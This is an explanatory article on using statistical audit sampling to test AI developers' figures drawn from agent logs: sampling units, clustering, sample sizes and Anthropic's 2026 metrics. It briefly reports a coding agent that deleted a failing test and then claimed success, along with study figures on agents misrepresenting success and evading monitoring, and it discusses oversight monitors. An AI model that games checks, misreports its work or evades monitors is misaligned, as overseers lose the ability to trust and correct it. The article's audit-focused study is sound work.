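# Statistical audit sampling of AI agent logs inside AI developers

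## What is audit sampling, and which figures about AI agents could it test?

Audit sampling is the practice of checking some of the records behind a reported figure in order to judge the figure as a whole. Financial auditors rely on it because a large company makes more payments in a year than any team could check one by one. AI developers now have a similar problem with the logs of their AI agents, which are AI models that work through an assignment step by step with tools such as a command line. The logs record every step, and no person could read them all. Developers have begun to publish figures based on these logs, including how much of a company's research the agents do, how often a safety system stops them, and how computing power is used. An assurer, meaning an independent party that examines a developer's reported figures and gives a conclusion on them, can use audit sampling to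 test these figures.

### The auditor's terms

*AS 2315* governs audit sampling in the United States. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The standard defines audit sampling as applying an audit procedure to fewer than all the items in an account balance or class of transactions, to evaluate some characteristic of that balance or class. For example, an auditor might compare some of a company's 40,000 supplier invoices with their delivery notes to estimate how much the 40,000 invoices overstate what the company owes. An auditor who pulls a few invoices to learn how the purchasing department operates is not sampling under this definition. Similarly, an assurer who reads twenty agent transcripts to get a feel for the work may learn a lot but has not tested any figure about the agents.

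The Board accepts both statistical and nonstatistical samples, as long as every item has an opportunity to be selected and the auditor can expect the sample to be representative. With statistical theory, the auditor can also quantify the risk that the sample is misleading. The methods described here are statistical because an assurer needs that number to defend a conclusion about a contested figure.

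A sample can mislead an auditor by chance. The Board calls this sampling risk, the possibility that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by applying the same test to every item. If 4 percent of the records in a log carry a wrong label, about one in every 59 random samples of 100 records will contain no wrong labels. Larger samples reduce this risk.

Nonsampling risk covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The auditor may choose a test that cannot find the error. For example, letters asking customers to confirm recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones. The auditor may also examine a faulty document and miss the fault. The Board defines nonsampling risk in paragraph .11 of the standard, and an amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026. In the wording in force until then, the Board holds that adequate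 planning and supervision can reduce the risk to a negligible level. That is a reasonable expectation for invoices but looks optimistic for agent logs, because experts may disagree about the purpose of a piece of work, and someone who reads every line can still miss a mistake in a long chain of research steps.

When the test concerns an amount, sampling risk can lead to either of two wrong conclusions. The auditor may accept a figure that is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to the people who rely on it (incorrect acceptance), or reject a figure that is sound (incorrect rejection). The Board gives the two errors different weight. An incorrect rejection leads the auditor to do more work, and the extra evidence ordinarily shows that the figure is sound. An incorrect acceptance has no such built-in remedy, because a clean result gives nobody a reason to look again.

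How small should the risk of incorrect acceptance be? The Board offers a simple model, with the caution that it does not include every factor:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a material error. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests, such as a comparison with last year's figures, miss it. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance that the auditor can then allow for the sample. In the Board's example, AR is 5 percent, IR is 100 percent, CR is 50 percent and AP is 30 percent, so TD is 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30), or 33 percent. The sample can be small because the auditor is also relying on the company's controls and the other tests.

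An assurer examining an agent log for the first time has much less to rely on, because nobody outside the company has tested its controls over the log and there is little history to compare it with. Setting CR and AP at 100 percent leaves TD at 5 percent, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Later engagements could allow a higher TD if the controls turned out to be good.

Auditors also distinguish between testing a control and testing an amount. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second employee to approve every large payment. Each sampled payment that does not show this approval is a deviation. The auditor compares the deviation rate with a tolerable rate, the highest rate the auditor can accept without changing the planned conclusion. The Board suggests a tolerable rate of 5 percent or less where the auditor relies heavily on the sample,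 and 10 percent or more where other evidence also supports the conclusion.

A test of an amount estimates how far a total is wrong. The auditor projects the errors in the sample onto the whole population. In one of the Board's examples, the auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items, and projects an overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then compares the projected error with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error in the total that the auditor can accept. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000 on a balance of $1 million, a projected error of $10,000 is reassuring, but one just under $50,000 is not, because the true error could easily be more than $50,000.

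A deviation from a control does not always produce an error in the recorded amount. A payment without the required signature may still be proper and correctly recorded. Similarly, an agent might start a large computing job without the human approval that company rules require, while the log still records the job's chip time to the minute. A low rate of missing approvals is also weak evidence that the log assigns chip time to the right kind of work.

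### What an agent log holds

An agent log is the developer's stored record of what its agents did. Its natural unit is the session, one continuous run of an agent on an assignment. A session consists of many actions, each a single step such as a command or a tool call. A full record of a session would include the assignment, the time of each action, the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), the model's written reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and any computing jobs the agent launched.

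This record is more detailed than the one most human work leaves. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a session in which an agent was asked to update a set of software tests. The agent failed to convert one test, deleted it, and wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then announced that the conversion was complete. An examiner who read only that announcement would have counted the session as a success. Zhang, who works at the research organisation Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions of coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2 percent of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share.

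AI agents write more than employees can practically read. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, would need half of their working week to read everything their agents write, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

Figures drawn from such a log are totals, classifications or event rates. A total, such as the number of chip-hours, agents or sessions, is wrong if entries are inflated, duplicated or missing. A classification sorts the work into categories, as when a developer reports the share that counts as AI research. It can be wrong even if every entry is accurate, because a person or model may have put entries in the wrong category. An event rate, like Zhang's 2 percent, gives how often something happened per session or per action. It leaves out any events missed by the person or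 software looking for them, and the rate gives no sign that they are missing.

### Anthropic's figures of September 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives a snapshot of how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. If figures like these ever govern such an agreement, developers will have reasons to want them high or low, which matters to an assurer.

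The headline figure, that Claude "leads" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, comes from classifying tasks. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them under 542 headings at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude investigated how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human at all. "Leads" means that AI does most of the work while a human gives high-level direction and supervises. The share at that level rose from under 1 percent in February to about 26 percent by August.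 More than 90 percent was at "collaborates" or higher, and none had reached full autonomy.

The 26 percent figure already relies on a sample, and models from the family under study did both the investigating and the grading. This leaves uncertainty that the percentage alone does not show.

About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at the same time in August, according to 杨's report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻. 杨 doesn't give a counting rule for this total, and an assurer would need one before testing it. A monthly average can differ widely from the peak on a busy afternoon. The total can also vary widely depending on whether an agent that hands parts of its assignment to five helpers counts as one agent or six. An assurer would also need a counting rule for another of Anthropic's totals, the finding by Wilmers and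 colleagues that hours of interactive agent work outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August.

The oversight figures are event rates. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks an agent's action before it executes and can block or adjust it. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent, or roughly 1 in 47,000, which is more than 21,000 actions. This rate measures what the monitor stopped. 杨 points out that it is neither the agents' error rate nor the rate at which they do dangerous things. A very low rate is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and with a lax monitor. Recounting the blocks would not show which explanation is right, so an assurer would need to sample the actions that the monitor let through and estimate how many it should have stopped.

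A second monitor reviews work after the fact. IT之家 reports that this monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The ranking is a control, and reviewing a random sample of the other flagged transcripts would directly test whether it puts the worst cases at the top.

Anthropic's third measurement is the share of computing power that goes to safety work. In the week of 13 to 20 July, this was about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent within the AI-driven part of that research. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is convincing for total computing, since chips are countable and expensive and somebody pays for them. The 6 percent is harder to verify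 because it also depends on which experiments are classified as safety research, which can't be metered on a chip. The figure also covers only one week. The PCAOB says that auditors testing controls should ideally be able to select items from the entire period under audit. The same principle applies here, because one July week, however carefully measured, can't represent a quarter in which a large training run might start or finish. Anthropic also cautions that the share is a poor gauge of total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models.

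### Proposals, and what the law asks for

Six months before Anthropic's release, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Audit sampling would help with only some of them. Five rest on experiments, such as tests of how well AI systems perform research tasks, and an outsider who doubts an experiment should rerun it. Two come from staff surveys. Most of the remaining seven rest on operational or company records, which auditors' methods suit surprisingly well.

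Chan and colleagues' list of permissions sets out what agents may do without human approval. They warn that documented permissions may not match practice, and a test of a control checks for that mismatch. They also propose counting incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research process. This count is an event rate, and it has the weakness already noted that systems that evade detection lower it. Another metric is the share of AI-produced outputs that have defects. To measure it, they suggest examining randomly selected subsets of code changes, data analyses and monitoring logs, which is already a sampling plan. The hard part is deciding what counts as a defect, which is fairly clear for code but open to reasonable disagreement for a scientific paper.

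Chan and colleagues' metric for the distribution of computing comes closest to Anthropic's third measurement. It would split a developer's computing among training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models (including research agents) and service to outside customers. A shift towards internal use, relative to outside service, could be a sign of growing automation. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as fairly feasible, because companies probably track computing meticulously to manage costs and plan hardware. The main difficulty they name is categorization, for which they suggest automatic classifiers, one to tag the jobs that staff and agents submit to the computing cluster and another to tag the agent logs. Classifiers would make the figure easy to produce, but the risk of error would then lie in the classifiers, where a systematic mistake can affect millions of records. Categories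 may also differ between companies, so two accurate figures might still not be comparable.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies would collect most of these numbers themselves and that outsiders might find them hard to verify. They give the example of a company that understates automation because it fears government intervention. They propose that independent third parties corroborate the results or collect the data under contract.

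None of the duties described in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) requires a developer to publish a number like the 26 percent or to have an independent party test it. The paper reviewed three sets of rules in April: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws require developers of frontier models to describe how they manage risks from their internal use of those models, and to report on those risks every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". They set no minimum standard for the risk management plan. Signatories of the European code must describe how a model has been used, including its use in developing or overseeing other models.

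They recommend that reports include more evidence, such as how much computing is used for experiments that AI models designed and coded compared with experiments by humans, and how much the company spends on running models for research compared with researchers' salaries. They also want a technical annex detailed enough to support auditing. They suggest measuring the fraction of software tasks in the company's own codebase that a model can solve, but admit that it is unclear how to count and weight the tasks.

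For now, outside checking depends on what developers agree to. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access to data and systems comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as these. Audit sampling requires this kind of access because the assurer must be able to draw any record in the log, not just those the developer offers. Developers may also restrict what evaluators can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

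### An invented log

No developer has opened its full agent log to the public, so the worked examples use an invented one. It covers one quarter, the reporting interval that SB 53 and the RAISE Act suggest. The fictional developer's agents ran 20 million sessions and used 40 million accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). The developer reports that 30 percent of each went to AI research and development.

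| Developer's label | Sessions | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | 6 million | 12 million |
| Everything else | 14 million | 28 million |
| Whole log | 20 million | 40 million |

This scale is plausible. If these agents acted as often as Anthropic's did in August, making more than a billion decisions a month, each session would average at least 150 actions. Sampling would still be practical for a log this large because, according to the PCAOB, population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

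Both rows average two accelerator-hours per session, but in a real log a few sessions that launch training jobs would use thousands, while many that edit a file or answer a question would use almost none. The 30 percent figures for sessions and for hours are therefore separate claims. The developer could label almost every session correctly and still be badly wrong about the hours, if the few mislabelled sessions were the ones that launched the largest jobs.

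The bottom two rows of the table matter as much as the top one. If an assurer drew only from the 6 million sessions labelled as AI research, it could discover that some were customer support or office work and that the developer had therefore overstated its figure. But it would not find research sessions that had been labelled as something else. The PCAOB likewise notes that auditors cannot find items omitted from accounts by sampling the recorded ones. If Chan and colleagues are right about the incentives, understatement is the error to worry about, so the assurer has to draw from the other 14 million sessions as well.

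## What should count as one item in an agent log?

Before drawing a sample, an assurer has to decide what counts as one item, which auditors call the sampling unit. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the professional body for American accountants, defines it as any of the individual elements that make up the population. The guide gives the example of a voucher that pays several invoices. The auditor can sample vouchers if the company requires one signature per voucher, but should sample the lines on the voucher if someone must authorise each invoice separately. The guide also warns that too broad a unit wastes effort, because an auditor who selects a ten-line invoice to test prices must check all ten lines.

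An auditor can divide an agent log into at least five kinds of unit: actions, sessions, assignments, computing jobs and accelerator-hours. An assignment here includes the work of any sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. The choice of unit can change the audit's result as well as its cost. Suppose a log holds 99 office sessions of 10 actions each and one research session of 990 actions. Research is 1 percent of the sessions but half of the actions, and a developer could correctly publish either figure as the share of agent work that goes to research.

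### How uneven sessions are

Real sessions also vary a great deal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, took about 45 seconds. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes in early January, about 60 times the median, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

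Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A model sorted the sessions by their main purpose:

| Main purpose of the session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing code | 26% |
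| Writing new code | 25% |
| Operating software | 17% |
| Planning or exploring | 14% |
| Analysis or prose | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

The share spent fixing code fell from 33 to 19 percent over the seven months, so a sample from October would have poorly represented the mix in April. The data also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. A developer's internal log would contain a lot of it.

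In the February study, Anthropic also drew 998,481 tool calls from the traffic of customers who connect their own software to its models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic cautioned that sampling by tool call over-represents work that takes many calls, such as repeated file edits. It has no reliable way to link those customers' requests into sessions, so it could not sample by session instead. Counting by tokens would change the shares again, because Anthropic (2026) found in its June economic index report that outputs use more tokens as the estimated value of the work rises.

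### Matching the unit to the figure

The unit should follow from the claim under test. Anthropic's three September measurements, of AI-led research, oversight and computing, each need a different one.

| Reported figure | Unit to sample |
|---|---|
| Share of research and development that AI leads | Assignment, with all its sub-agents |
| Share of sessions that count as AI research | Session |
| Rate at which a monitor blocks, or should have blocked, actions | Action |
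| Share of large computing jobs with human approval | Computing job |
| Share of computing power that goes to safety research | Accelerator-hour |
| Number of agents running at once | A moment in time |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong. A sub-agent takes its instructions from another agent, so its session looks fully automated even when a human is closely directing the lead agent. An assurer who sampled sessions would overstate how much of the research is led by AI.

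Accelerator-hours need an extra step because nobody can examine an hour of chip time by itself. The assurer selects an hour, then examines the job that used it and the session that launched the job. This gives larger jobs a greater chance of selection, which a test of total accelerator-hours requires. To check how many agents run at once, the assurer would pick random moments in the quarter and count the active sessions at each.

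How a company files its records can limit the choice of item. The AICPA guide describes systems that let an auditor trace a voucher back to its purchase order but not the other way round. Similarly, if each computing job's record includes its session's identifier but session records do not list their jobs, an assurer may have to sample jobs rather than sessions.

### Rules for counting nested agents, long sessions and jobs

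These units have clear boundaries only if the log follows fixed rules. The developer should write the rules down before computing any figure, and the assurer should test whether the log follows them.

Nested agents cause the most obvious problem. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a developer's account by rulestack on dev.to, reports that a single prompt to a coding agent ran for 23 hours and that 22 long-lived "teammate" agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. Counting all 3.57 billion under the lead agent and then counting each teammate's tokens again under that teammate would give a total of 5.91 billion, which is 66 percent too high. Leaving the teammates out would miss nearly two thirds of the usage.

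The remedy is to treat each agent's run as its own session, containing only that agent's actions, tokens and jobs, and to record which session started it. An assignment then consists of all the sessions that trace back to the same original request, and its total is the sum of their totals. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can store these links because each operation has an identifier and can record the identifier of the operation that started it. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced such traces for its agents in October.

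An agent that stays running and takes requests from several others needs a further rule. When a request arrives from a different assignment, the log should open a new session and attach it to the assignment that made the request. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes a company where, in one November week, 57 percent of Claude usage went on turns that began with another agent's message. People started about 20 percent. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a software vendor's research blog (jellyfishresearch), defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. That definition suits a study of human supervision, but it would not separate most of the work at SoluTerminal into items.

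Auditors should also classify a sub-agent's session by the purpose of the assignment it belongs to. An agent that reformats a spreadsheet for a training experiment is contributing to AI research, even though its session looks like office work when read alone.

For sessions that stay open for days, a sound rule would count an agent's time only while its model is generating text or one of its tools is running. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's reading of the company's employment report, reports that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for human input than working. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80 percent of session delays to such waiting. If an agent works for two hours and waits for eight, its session's elapsed time is five times its working time. Whether waiting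 is counted therefore matters for interpreting the finding by Wilmers and colleagues that interactive agent hours outnumber employees' hours 6 to 1. *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (爱范儿, 2026) explains that the hours of parallel agents are added together, so three agents that work for an hour each count as three hours.

Long sessions also cross quarter boundaries. If the developer logs a session only when it finishes, one still running on the last day of a quarter is missing from that quarter. If both quarters include it, the developer counts it twice. The simplest rule is to count each session once, in the quarter when it began, but to count actions and accelerator-hours in the quarter when they occurred. The developer then needs a separate list for accelerator-hours, because some of this quarter's computing comes from sessions that began in the previous quarter.

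The largest gaps probably come from jobs that outlive their session. Suppose an agent launches a training job on 1,000 chips and finishes its session ten minutes later, while the job runs for three days. The job uses 72,000 accelerator-hours, but a developer that measured computing only while the session was open would record 167. The log could also count hours twice if a second agent checks on the job the next day and the log assigns the same hours to that agent's session. Each job should therefore have its own record, and all its hours until it stops should go to the session that launched it. If an agent restarts a failed job, that counts as a new job because it uses the chips again.

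### Why records from one session are not independent

Twenty actions from one session are not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because the same agent took all of them on one assignment with one set of instructions. If the agent misunderstood the assignment at the start, many of its later actions will be wrong for the same reason.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, r. When r is 0, two actions from the same session are no more alike than two from different sessions. When r is 1, actions from the same session always give the same result, so reading a second one adds no information. This happens when software copies a session's label onto every action in it.

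The loss of precision follows from a short calculation. Let each record have variance V, and let any two records from the same session have covariance rV. The sum of m independent records has variance mV. If all m come from one session, the covariances add m(m - 1)rV. Dividing the larger variance by the smaller gives the design effect, the factor by which this way of sampling raises the variance:

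design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × r

If an assurer samples 20 actions from each of 50 sessions and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 1,000 actions then give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. If 10 percent of them fail the test, the correct 95 percent margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points, but an assurer who ignored the clustering would report about 1.9.

The same 1,000 actions are worth far more when they come from more sessions:

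| How the 1,000 actions are drawn | Design effect | Equivalent independent actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 1,000 sessions | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 5 from each of 200 sessions | 2.2 | 455 |
| 20 from each of 50 sessions | 6.7 | 149 |
| 50 from each of 20 sessions | 15.7 | 64 |

Sampling more actions from the same 50 sessions adds little information. However many actions the assurer reads, the sample cannot provide more information than 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent actions would.

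The formula assumes the same number of records from every session. The value of r depends on the property under test, and an assurer can estimate it from a small pilot sample. Without a pilot, the cautious choice is r = 1, which treats 50 sessions as 50 observations.

Sessions can also resemble one another. Anthropic allowed for this in its study of 400,000 sessions by clustering standard errors by user, even though the 235,000 users averaged fewer than two sessions each. The problem is much larger inside a developer. If 5,000 employees were responsible for the 20 million sessions in the invented log, each would account for an average of 4,000, and one employee's standing instructions could cause the same fault in all of that employee's sessions. A lead agent's misreading of a task likewise passes to its sub-agents. The assurer should therefore calculate the design effect for the largest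 group of records that share a likely cause of error, which may be all the records from one assignment or one person rather than one session.

### Ways to draw the sample

A simple random sample of 1,000 actions from a log this large would usually come from almost 1,000 different sessions, which would avoid most of the clustering. But reviewing the sample would be slow, because an examiner often can't judge an action without first understanding the session around it.

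Two-stage selection reduces this problem by choosing sessions first and then actions within them. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to understand a session and 2 minutes to judge each action, again with r = 0.3. In 100 hours, an assurer who takes one action per session gets 187 independent observations. Taking 20 per session gives the equivalent of about 254, and taking six gives about 341. The best number per session is roughly the square root of (C / c) × (1 - r) / r, where C is the time it takes to understand a session and c is the time it takes to judge an action. In this example it is 5.9. The method helps most when sessions are slow to understand and the actions within them vary. For a property of the whole session, such as its label, a second stage adds no information.

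Two-stage selection can over-represent actions from short sessions. If every session has the same chance of selection and the assurer takes six actions from each, an action in a 40-action session is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one in a 4,000-action session. The assurer must either weight the results to correct for this or select sessions with probability proportional to their number of actions.

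Stratification means dividing the log into groups and sampling each one separately. The PCAOB notes that an auditor may need a smaller sample if the items within each group are relatively similar, and it requires the auditor to project each group's errors separately before adding them. Suppose the assurer checks 200 of the 6 million sessions that the fictional developer labelled as AI research and finds 16 wrong labels, then checks 200 of the other 14 million and finds 2. Applying each sample's error rate to its whole group gives 480,000 and 140,000 wrong labels, a total of 620,000, or 3.1 percent of the log. Pooling the two samples would give a higher estimate of 4.5 percent (18 out of 400), because the research sessions make up half the sample but only 30 percent of the log.

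Stratification helps when the groups have different error rates, or when an important group is so small that a random sample might miss it, such as sessions that launch large training jobs. The assurer can examine all of the largest jobs and sample the rest, as auditors do with a company's purchases.

In systematic selection, the assurer takes items at a fixed interval from a random starting point. To draw 1,000 sessions from 20 million, the assurer takes every 20,000th session. The method is easy to carry out and, if the log is in time order, spreads the sample evenly over the quarter. It fails when the log has a pattern that matches the interval. The AICPA guide describes a construction payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers. An auditor who picks every tenth name will get either all the crew leaders or none. Similarly, if a log lists each lead agent followed by nine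 sub-agents, an interval of 20,000 will select either only lead agents or none, because 20,000 is a multiple of 10. Random numbers avoid the problem, as does an interval that does not match the pattern.

Reading everything from a few chosen days gives much weaker evidence than the number of entries suggests. The guide calls this a block sample and counts three days of vouchers as 3 sampling units out of 250 business days, however many vouchers the auditor reads. By that method, Anthropic's July week of computing data is a single block.

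### When one rule causes millions of errors

Software has to assign most of the labels in a log of 20 million sessions. Suppose the fictional developer's software labels all work in a certain code folder as "everything else", and a research team has since moved its experiments into that folder. The software then mislabels 600,000 sessions, or 3 percent of the log. At 150 actions per session, that is 90 million mislabeled actions.

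A random sample of 300 sessions would contain about nine mislabelled sessions. The resulting estimate of 3 percent would be sound, since random selection works whatever the cause of the errors. But its margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly 200,000 to 1 million. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points by sampling alone would take about 112,000 sessions.

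Reading the nine sessions closely takes far less work. If the assurer notices that they all come from the same folder, the developer can find the rule and search the log for every session it labelled. A small sample of those sessions would show whether the rule was wrong every time or only sometimes. After the correction, the assurer still has to estimate the errors in the rest of the log, because the faulty rule explains only the errors in the sessions it labelled.

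The PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number. An error may come from carelessness or misunderstood instructions, and it may reflect a mistake in applying a principle or a disagreement about the principle itself. The outdated folder rule is a mistake in application. A team that leaves all safety testing out of AI research may disagree with the assurer about what research includes, and correcting a line of code would not settle that. If someone wrote the folder rule to lower the reported share of research, the assurer would have to reconsider other figures from the same people, because the PCAOB holds that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry than an error does.

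Auditors sample manual controls more than automated ones because an employee may forget to check a payment, while a fixed program treats the same input the same way each time. An auditor can therefore test an automated control with one example of each kind of case, then confirm that nobody changed the program during the period. That confirmation relies on restricting who can make changes. The PCAOB says that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend on dividing duties between people, so the assurer would inspect the access permissions and the history of changes. If the developer did replace its labelling software mid-quarter, the assurer should treat the sessions before and after the change as separate strata, so that good results from one version don't hide errors in the other.

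Testing the rules directly also catches errors that a sample would probably miss. A rule that affects one session in 1,000 would mislabel 20,000 sessions in the invented log, but a random sample of 300 would have a 74 percent chance of including none of them.

This approach works less well when an AI model assigns the labels. The model may label two nearly identical sessions differently, so one example of each kind of case proves little, and a wrong label may not come from a single line of code that someone can correct. The assurer needs a sample from each version of the model, and can also compare the model's labels with records that the model did not produce. Anthropic made this comparison for Claude Code sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code, and found code changes in the automatic records of more than 90 percent of them. Sorting the sessions without recorded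 changes by team, folder and type of agent would show whether the mismatches are scattered or share a cause.

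## How many records must be checked to test an error rate?

Many claims about an agent log concern how often something happens, such as the share of sessions with a wrong label or the share of large computing jobs that start without approval. Auditors test these claims with attribute sampling, which estimates how often a yes-or-no property occurs. They mark each sampled item as a pass or a deviation, then calculate the highest deviation rate consistent with the results. The sample size depends mostly on how low a rate the auditor wants to confirm. About 60 items are enough to test for a rate of 5 percent, but an auditor needs more than 100,000 to have a good chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 47,000 actions.

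### Planning the test

Suppose the fictional developer requires an employee to approve every computing job of more than 100 accelerator-hours before it starts. Its agents launched 8,000 such jobs in the quarter, and an assurer wants to know whether employees approved them.

The assurer first defines a deviation. Under the AICPA guide, the definition depends on what the company's rule requires. If the rule requires a "Paid" stamp on every paid invoice, a missing stamp is a deviation. A vaguer fault, such as poor cancellation of the supporting documents, is not, because the rule doesn't cover it. In the example, a deviation is a job with no approval on record from before its start time. This definition includes a job that an employee approved ten minutes late, but not one that an employee approved without reading the request. Careless approval may well be the bigger danger, but testing for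 it would require a different definition and different evidence.

When protection depends on two controls working together, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat them as a single procedure. If the developer relied on both an approval and a cap on the number of chips, an approved job that exceeded the cap would be a deviation.

Next the assurer chooses a tolerable deviation rate and an acceptable risk of passing a control whose true deviation rate is as high as the tolerable rate. For auditors who want a number, the PCAOB mentions a risk of 5 to 10 percent. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which guides audits of US federal agencies, generally uses 10 percent for controls because the auditor also learns about them from other tests. The example keeps the 5 percent risk suggested earlier for a first examination of an agent log and also sets the tolerable rate at 5 percent.

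The assurer also needs a rough estimate of the true error rate. Auditors usually take it from the previous year's results. For a log that nobody has audited before, a pilot sample of a few dozen jobs could provide it. If the expected rate is above the tolerable rate, the test is pointless, and the assurer should plan the rest of the work assuming that the control is unreliable.

### The sample size when no deviations are expected

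If 5 percent of the jobs lack approval, a job drawn at random has a 95 percent chance of being properly approved. The chance that two random jobs are both approved is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that n of them are is 0.95 to the power n. The assurer wants a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the true rate were that high:

(1 - tolerable rate)^n ≤ risk

Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

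n = ln(risk) / ln(1 - tolerable rate)

With the risk and the error rate being tested both at 5 percent, the required sample size is -2.996 / -0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59. The AICPA lists the same number. GAO/CIGIE lists 58, which leaves the risk at 5.1 percent. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low.

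Lower tolerable rates need much larger samples:

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence, no deviations allowed | 95% confidence, no deviations allowed | 95% confidence, one deviation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For low tolerable error rates, the sample size needed for 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the tolerable rate. Cutting the tolerable rate to a tenth therefore requires ten times as many records, while raising confidence from 90 to 95 percent requires only about 30 percent more.

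### Leaving room for a few deviations

A plan that allows no deviations is cheap, but it often fails good controls. If only 1 percent of the jobs lack approval, a sample of 59 still has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. The assurer would then reject a control that was well within the tolerable rate. A larger sample that allows a few deviations makes this mistake less likely. Each of the following plans, whose sizes come from AICPA, keeps the risk of passing a control with a 5 percent deviation rate at 5 percent:

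| Deviations allowed | Sample size | Chance of failing a control whose true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% |

The required sample grows as the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate. The AICPA gives 361 items for an expected rate of 3 percent, but only as an illustration, because it doubts that testing a company's control on that scale would be worth the cost. A sample that large may be easier to justify for a published figure about AI agents, especially when checking an approval takes only a few minutes.

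The assurer has to choose the sampling plan before seeing any results. Suppose an assurer draws 59 jobs, finds one deviation and draws 34 more. If those are clean, the assurer passes the control because the table allows one deviation in 93. This gives a bad control two chances to pass. At a true deviation rate of 5 percent, the chance of passing is 4.8 percent on the first attempt plus 2.6 percent on the second, or about 7.5 percent. GAO/CIGIE therefore forbids auditors to enlarge a failed sample and then judge it with the ordinary tables.

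An auditor can add items to a sample if the plan allows for it from the start. AICPA describes a four-step plan for a 5 percent tolerable rate and a 10 percent risk. The auditor first examines 50 items, passes the control if there are no deviations, and fails it if there are four. With one to three deviations, the auditor examines 51 more. The sample can grow to 203 items, and each step allows one more deviation for a pass. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, this plan takes 65 items on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample.

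### Drawing and examining the items

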